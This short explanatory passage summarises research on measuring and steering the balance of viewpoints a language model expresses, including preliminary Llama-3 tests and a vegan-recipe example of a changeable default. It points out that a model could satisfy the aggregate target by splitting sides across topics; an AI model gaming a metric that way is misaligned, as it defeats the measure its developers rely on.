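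The practical version of the method uses a language model to judge which viewpoint each answer expresses, then measures the mix over many prompts combined. A model could therefore meet the target by taking one side on every work question and the other on every family question. In two preliminary tests with a Llama-3 model, training favoured one side of one pair of values, and the method moved the mix on another pair closer to its target.

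A narrow default is acceptable if users can easily change it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Developers who accept such a default should test whether the assistant can still switch after fine-tuning, because models in these experiments often lost that ability.
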